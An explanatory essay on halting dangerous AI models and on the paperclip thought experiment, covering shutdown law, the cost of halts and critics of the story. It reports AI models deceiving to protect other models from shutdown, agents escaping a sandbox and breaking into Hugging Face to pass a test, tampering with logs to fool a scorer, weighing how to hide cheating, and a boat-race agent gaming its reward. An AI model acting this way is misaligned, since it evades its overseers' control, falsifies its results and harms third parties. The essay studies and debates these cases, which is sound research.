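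Withdrawing a model may also involve other models, if companies use AI agents to run their servers. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes an experiment at two University of California campuses in which models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted deceptively to keep other AI systems from being shut down. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying human loyalty or avoiding what they perceived as harm to another agent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class the experiment as a stress test of only medium realism, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The result is still a reason not to let one AI agent control another's shutdown without human supervision.

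### Stopping copies across the world

If a dangerous AI had already spread to many machines, the people trying to stop it would first have to find out whose it was and where it was running. *Infinite Potential*, from the US research organisation RAND, describes an exercise there in which participants played senior national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who was behind the attack before they could settle on an international response. OpenAI had the same problem on a much smaller scale when it did not realise that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

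In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures against an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue system. He chose measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none was reliable and that each carried great uncertainty and a risk of catastrophic side effects.

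The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons exploded high above the Earth. In 1962, a US nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, nearly 1,500 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also threaten nearby electricity and water supplies and hospitals, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. A copy of the AI in a shielded building or on another continent could survive.

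Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but no single government or company could do it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, so a global shutdown would need cooperation from many governments and companies. Egypt's government cut off most of the country for five days in 2011, and the OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million, not counting the wider harm to business. A worldwide shutdown would also interrupt payments, deliveries and emergency services. Copies of the AI could no longer coordinate, but they would keep running on their own machines, and the people trying to remove them would lose their main way of sharing instructions, as happened to sites that disconnected themselves during the Morris worm.

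Tool AI would do the least immediate harm if it worked, but it would have to enter other people's machines too. In 2003, somebody released the Welchia worm, which entered computers to remove another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the missing security update. Welchia produced so much traffic that it overloaded many of the networks it entered. An AI able to defeat a capable opponent could do much more damage if its designers made a mistake.

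Vermeer's study is a preliminary look at last resorts and does not cover slower police work. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, a large network of infected computers, and later used them to send out a program that removed the infection. The operation caused little disruption, but criminals had rebuilt Emotet by November. It also relied on the infected machines taking orders from servers that police could find. Copies of an AI that can each run independently would not need such servers.

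### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest legal requirement for an off switch. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Companies that use these systems must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee them. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help run power grids.

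These duties would have begun in August 2026, but the EU delayed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 mostly helps people end the use of one system in one place. It does not require a developer to be able to find and stop every copy of a model. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it probably would not cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

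California came closer to a rule for whole models with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down all the copies they controlled. It would not have covered copies on other people's machines, and developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in September 2026 he signed an order to explore new AI rules, including a possible kill switch.

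### Why people delay a halt they could order

A legal power to stop a system is of little use if nobody wants to pay for stopping it. The cost of a halt is immediate and certain, while the harm it prevents might never have happened, and much of that harm would fall on other people. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million for each day it withdrew a model, and its engineers think there is a 1% chance that another day of use would cause $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so a halt is worthwhile for society. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss from waiting is $20 million, which is less than the cost of a halt. A halt would save the developer money only if it were liable for more than a quarter of the damage.

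A company that halts its model may also lose customers to competitors, and they may not come back. Customers can also press the company to reverse its decision. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI had removed the model for commercial reasons, so the reversal doesn't show that it would give in to customers if the model were seriously dangerous, but a safety halt would affect the same customers.

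Once hospitals, banks and airlines depend on a system, stopping it can be dangerous too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. A sudden halt to a widely used AI model could cause similar disruption. The people in charge would know that halting it over a false alarm could do serious harm, so they would have good reason to ask for more evidence first, and waiting for that evidence would use up the response window.

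Companies can reduce what they would lose in a halt by keeping an older model or a manual procedure ready to take over, and by practising the switch. A hospital that can return to its old scheduling system in ten minutes loses little if the alarm is false. Companies can also decide in advance what will trigger a halt, as stock exchanges do for trading pauses, so that nobody has to argue for an expensive decision during an emergency. However, standby systems cost money even when nothing goes wrong, and staff forget how to do work that AI has taken over, so the fallback is likely to get worse the longer a company goes without using it.

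## Does the paperclip story mislead or clarify?

The paperclip story clearly shows that a machine could do enormous harm without any ill will towards people, but it does not help anyone judge how likely that is. The usual version also suggests that the danger comes from a badly worded request, which Eliezer Yudkowsky says was not the lesson he intended. Some critics call the story incoherent, and an economist has argued that the machine would hold itself back, but both objections are weaker than they first seem. The complaint that the story leaves out institutions is fair if people treat the story as a forecast.

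### What a thought experiment can show

A thought experiment can isolate one factor. Galileo imagined a ball rolling across a perfectly smooth, level surface, where nothing would slow it down. No such surface exists, but imagining one shows what friction does. A thought experiment can also show that something is possible, by describing a case without contradiction. And it can prompt an intuition, as when philosophers ask whether it would be right to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

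Bostrom's paperclip story leaves out malice, rivals and budgets, so only the machine's goal and abilities explain the outcome. If a very intelligent machine with a pointless goal is possible, intelligence does not guarantee decent motives. The story also gives many people their first sense that a machine might be dangerous without hating anyone.

The paperclip story doesn't show how likely such a disaster is. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues against predictions of technological doom in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), and the introduction to his essay quotes his remark that disaster scenarios are easy to play out in "the probability-free zone of our imaginations". He is right, and vivid detail can even push people's estimates in the wrong direction. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the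 United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break was. The second group gave higher estimates, although a break with an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

A paperclip story with nanotechnology and space factories is less probable than a vaguer story about an AI that acquires too many resources, even if it is easier to picture. The same caution applies to the critics, because an engineer shutting down the AI in time is also easy to picture.

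### Would a clever machine misunderstand what people meant?

Pinker first considers machines that seize power simply because they are intelligent. He replies that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans like to dominate rivals because evolution made them that way, and an engineered machine need not share the trait. This is a good argument against the plots of many films, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip machine, which takes power only because power helps it make paperclips.

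Pinker separately argues that stories of machines that follow orders too literally are self-refuting. People would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The AI would have to be clever enough to transmute elements, yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In one of his examples, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town to do it. Pinker thinks that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker meant are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to add them.

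The usual reply is that understanding a wish is different from wanting to fulfill it. A con artist understands well what his victims want. Pinker himself writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If he is right, a machine could know exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue something else. It might be excellent at weighing conflicting goals, but it would weigh only the goals it had. If the dam's controller's only goal is to manage the water level, it will give the town no weight, even if it fully understands that people live there.

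The Hugging Face incident gives this reply some support, since agents often joined the attack after acknowledging that it was wrong. But Pinker's argument still partly applies to current language models, because developers train them to act on what users mean, and they usually do.

His other premise is that people wouldn't suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world. He points out that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. By his own account, though, governments and engineers achieved this by learning from accident statistics. The same method should work for most AI failures but, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, not for one that leaves nobody to learn from it.

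The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil, thinks Pinker never engages with the serious version of the argument. *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* reproduces a passage in which Torres accuses Pinker's book of attacking "a small village of straw men", including on superintelligence. The charge is a little harsh, since many retellings of the paperclip story do describe a machine that takes an order too literally, and Pinker's argument is a reasonable answer to those.

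In *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (Skeptic, 2024), Michael Shermer repeats Pinker's argument and adds one from the science writer Michael Chorost. Chorost argues that an AI cannot want anything until it has feelings. Once it has them, in his view, it will live among people who reward and punish it, so it will have to develop a moral sense. By the time it could imagine covering the Earth in solar panels, it would know that this was wrong.

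Shermer's own article contains a counterexample to the claim about feelings. He writes that IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without knowing it was playing a game or feeling any pleasure at winning. A paperclip machine would likewise not need feelings to pursue paperclips. The claim about punishment is stronger, but it holds only while people can punish the machine, and punishment may teach a system to avoid getting caught.

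### Would the machine refuse to build powerful successors?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) accepts that the machine's only goal is to make paperclips and that people could not control it, but argues that it might still leave everyone's property alone.

Gans starts from a "jungle" economy, a model in which a stronger agent can simply take whatever a weaker one owns. An AI that is stronger than every human, and can always make use of more resources, takes everything. But strength has a price, so Gans asks how much of it the AI would buy. Suppose people own 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and the AI chooses a fraction *y* of them to rob. It then has

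resources for paperclips = 100*y* − cost of the power to take them.

If the power to rob a fraction *y* of people requires 40*y*² units of resources, robbing everyone brings in 100 units and uses 40. The AI robs everyone, because the remaining 60 units are the most it can get. If the power requires 100*y*² units, robbing everyone would use up all the proceeds. The AI then does best by robbing only the weaker half, which brings in 50 units and uses 25. So even a paperclip machine with no self-restraint takes the whole world only if the power to do so requires few enough resources.

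The argument for self-restraint also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip machine then faces the same problem as its makers. A power-seeking successor would have a different goal and greater strength, so it would take the paperclip machine's resources and leave it with no paperclips. A sufficiently intelligent machine would foresee this and never switch the successor on. It could still switch on research AIs, because it could withhold resources from them.

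Gans acknowledges that his result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, or can write a goal for its successor that the successor will keep. In his shorter account, *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), he adds that a person might deliberately build an AI to acquire power, and he considers this the greater risk.

The model also treats loss of control as certain. In Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans writes that the machine would have to be 100% certain of controlling its successor. But a machine that values every paperclip equally would accept a gamble. Suppose it can make a million paperclips without a successor, a trillion with a successor it controls, and none if it loses control of the successor. It should switch the successor on if its chance of keeping control is better than one in a million. People take a similar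 gamble in Gans's own account, since he assumes that somebody will switch on the paperclip machine despite the danger.

Gans's other assumption did not hold in the Hugging Face incident. The agents gained control of other people's servers with skills they already had from training, and did not need to build a successor. His argument would be stronger for an AI that started out powerless, as the one in his model does.

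He concludes that a self-restrained machine would get its resources by trade, so it could not make people worse off. But trade protects only the people who take part in it, not, for example, households whose electricity bills rise because a machine outbids them.

The legal scholar Peter Salib independently reached a similar view of self-improvement in 2024. He and the philosopher Simon Goldstein summarise it in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025). They make the more cautious claim that a rational AI would not *necessarily* want to build a more powerful version of itself, because it could not guarantee that the new version would share its goals. This seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that runaway self-improvement is inevitable, but it is not enough reason to rely on an AI to refrain from improving itself.

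### What the story leaves out

Bostrom's story, in which a machine expands from a factory to the whole Earth, leaves out customers, regulators and competitors. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these omissions make the story misleading, because organisations adopt technology in stages and trust a system with important jobs only after it has worked reliably in minor ones. In their view, a system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense would fail long before it controlled anything important.

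Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a smaller paperclip story. Somebody asks a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the clips, and its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They accept that a system might behave well only while people are testing it, but they regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside the system, use other AI to help detect deception, and add further safeguards such as financial controls and hardened infrastructure.

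Thought experiments leave things out on purpose, so the omissions don't weaken the paperclip story as an argument about what is possible. Galileo could ignore friction when he reasoned about rolling balls, but anyone predicting where a real ball will stop has to include it. Similarly, anyone who uses the paperclip story as a forecast has to include the shops, police, auditors and rival firms it omits.

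How much friction they provide is disputed. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, argues that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools that predict sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without institutional approval. It also cites the chatbot Grok, which in July 2025 began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its developer took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it after it returned.

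Narayanan and Kapoor make a fair point about how much people use AI, though not about how cautiously they use it. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their argument is harder to defend for AI companies, which, as AI Futures Project points out, face little regulation and can use their newest models immediately.

OpenAI's conduct also tests the claim about the robot, with mixed results. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company let the evaluation run after it first saw its models leaving their sandbox, so the shutdown was far from immediate. Shermer predicts that any turn for the worse will come with "road signs" and enough time to act. People at OpenAI saw such signs but let the evaluation continue for weeks. However, all of this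 happened during testing and training, before anyone had put the main model in charge of anything important. This is roughly when Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to come to light.

"AI as Normal Technology" also calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question. It compares this risk to that of an asteroid that in early 2025 appeared to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. It treats nuclear war as different because that risk depends on future events that no observation today can settle.

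AI Futures Project replies that the line between speculative risks and other risks is not so clear. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the risk before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. AI Futures Project compares dismissing speculative risks to early 2020, when some people declined to worry about COVID-19 because predictions of a pandemic depended on unproven assumptions.

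Both sides have a point. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the story's assumptions hold for real systems, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is then 2%, and anyone who has to act today should treat it like any other 2% risk of catastrophe. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that research into whether the assumptions hold could raise that estimate to 20% or cut it to zero, and that retelling the story cannot change it.

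### The lesson that Yudkowsky intended

Yudkowsky thinks the popular version misleads people. In October 2022 he complained on Twitter that people had wrongly concluded from it that an AI is dangerous because it does exactly what someone foolishly told it to do. The Alignment Forum entry distinguishes an outer alignment failure, in which people give a system the wrong goal, from an inner alignment failure, in which people aim for a sensible goal but training produces a system with a different one. Yudkowsky says he meant an inner failure. In his version nobody asked for paperclips, and the machine ended up valuing tiny molecular shapes that happened to look like them. The entry now uses the name "squiggle maximizer", which is harder to mistake for something a person ordered.

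The two lessons call for different remedies. If the danger is in the instruction, people can write a better one, such as "make 500 paperclips, spend no more than $20 and don't hurt anyone". If training has already given the system some other goal, a better instruction may make no difference. The agent that learned to hoard keys is a small, real example of the second problem, because its training had correctly rewarded it for opening chests.

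The squiggle version also avoids Pinker's charge of incoherence. Its machine understands that people would hate a world full of squiggles, but this has no effect on what it does.

It is less clear that the popular reading gets the history wrong. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the programmers make an error in designing the goal, which is much closer to an outer failure. In a mailing list message that March, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI devoted to making endless paperclips seems stupid to people only because of their own moral make-up. His point is about how peculiar human values are, and it fits either reading. He may well have had inner failures in mind, but someone who learned the story from Bostrom did not misread it.

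The squiggle version also has a weakness, because it makes the learned goal look random. Salib and Goldstein argue that a language model learns by imitating human text, so its goals should be roughly human. They find it hard to imagine such a model neurotically recounting a pile of paperclips and consuming the world in the process. However, they warn that newer models get further training that rewards correct answers to hard problems, which could push them back towards strange and single-minded behaviour.

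Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) makes the same point with more confidence. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, thinks that this extra training gives models goals based on succeeding at tasks. Such a system's goals would be to finish its current task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and perhaps to become more capable in general, rather than to make squiggles. These goals are easier to predict than squiggles, and people can test for them.

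### Why the goal is absurd

The main defence of the paperclip story is that it shows how a machine could do harm without malice. Many older stories give dangerous machines a grudge or a lust for power, so people who have absorbed them will look for hostility as the warning sign. They would miss the danger from the paperclip machine, which shows none. The Alignment Forum entry concludes that a very powerful AI without specifically benevolent goals would be almost as dangerous as one with malevolent goals. This is an important point, but it holds only for an AI powerful enough to take what its goal requires.

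The entry also explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry little emotional weight compared with curing cancer or winning a war. If Bostrom's machine had killed everyone to eliminate cancer, readers might have argued about whether the goal was noble or how many lives a cure would save. With paperclips, they can concentrate on how the goal leads to the harm. The entry lists other goals that would make the same point, including the kind-sounding goal of increasing the number of smiles, which an AI pursues by rearranging people's faces.

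However, the story's absurdity can also mislead, because people who find the goal silly may dismiss the whole worry. A critic can truthfully say that nobody will ever build a paperclip maximiser, and people may stop thinking there. But this doesn't show that machines with more plausible goals would be safe.

### How well the story fits the incidents of 2026

The paperclip story and the Hugging Face incident are most alike in the gap between ends and means. The agents broke into another company to do well in a test. Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of models going to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Nobody has reported that the agents bore Hugging Face any ill will. Alexander explicitly compares the two, saying that the AI, like the paperclip machine, was only doing what it was told, and that people did not like the result.

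This reading, which Yudkowsky complained about, is too simple for agents that knew they had gone beyond their assignment. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents tried to tamper with logs to get the scorer to accept cheating. Alexander describes a related case at Anthropic, in which the model Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking. Researchers using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words saw it considering how to cover its tracks. In both cases the systems appear to have known what people wanted and done something else, which is closer to Yudkowsky's lesson than to a genie that takes a wish literally. The Anthropic case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since looking inside the model worked.

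The story fits badly in other respects. Bostrom imagined a single machine with an endless task, whereas this case involved many agents with a limited goal. The agents also did not all agree. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* (Wijk and colleagues) describes one that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. A single-minded maximiser would have joined the attack if doing so improved its chances.

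The agents were also easy to notice. Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that security researchers considered the attack old-fashioned and stoppable. Alexander lists further differences that make the incident less alarming: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, and Hugging Face used another AI model to work out what had happened. Bostrom's superintelligence would not have made such visible mistakes or left its victims with tools good enough to investigate it.

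Telling the incident as a runaway story can itself do harm. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described it as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations", the neuroscientist Anil Seth called his account dangerously misleading because of its language. Marcus (2026) agreed in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, and thought Patel's account mixed sound ideas with crazy ones. Seth did not deny that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things, and he took the incident as a reason to improve testing and sandboxes.

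The choice of words may also affect who gets blamed. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect the test's design and management's decisions risk building OpenAI's defence for it. This is a practical worry because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times that the company also benefits because, by warning that its technology is dangerous, it tells investors that the technology is powerful.

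The paperclip story encourages this habit. Its programmers make one mistake at the beginning and then disappear, and the machine does everything else. At OpenAI, human decisions mattered throughout. These objections concern how people describe the incident and who should answer for it, but it is still necessary to explain why agents that had recognised a rule went on to break it.

### A boat race as an alternative

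Narayanan and Kapoor mention a real example that teachers could use instead. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game about racing boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed a good racer would score well. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles there, caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race. On average, it scored about 20% higher than human players.

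The boat race has the great advantage that it happened, so nobody can call it incoherent. It shows in under a minute how a reasonable-looking measure can differ from what people want. The example doesn't depend on superintelligence or on assumptions about feelings, and the agent's mistake is too mundane for anyone to read as malice.

The boat race also leaves out most of what makes the paperclip story alarming. The agent had no use for money, computers or anyone's password, because nothing outside the game could raise its score. It had no reason to hide and could not have resisted being switched off. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from cases like this that such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. A student who knew only the boat race might well agree, and would have little reason to expect agents to break into another company to pass a test.

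The boat race also doesn't correct the misreading that bothers Yudkowsky, since the researchers rewarded the wrong thing and the agent learned to get it. Anyone watching the screen could see what had gone wrong by the second lap, so the example doesn't show how hard it can be to notice a failure in a company that runs thousands of agents at once.
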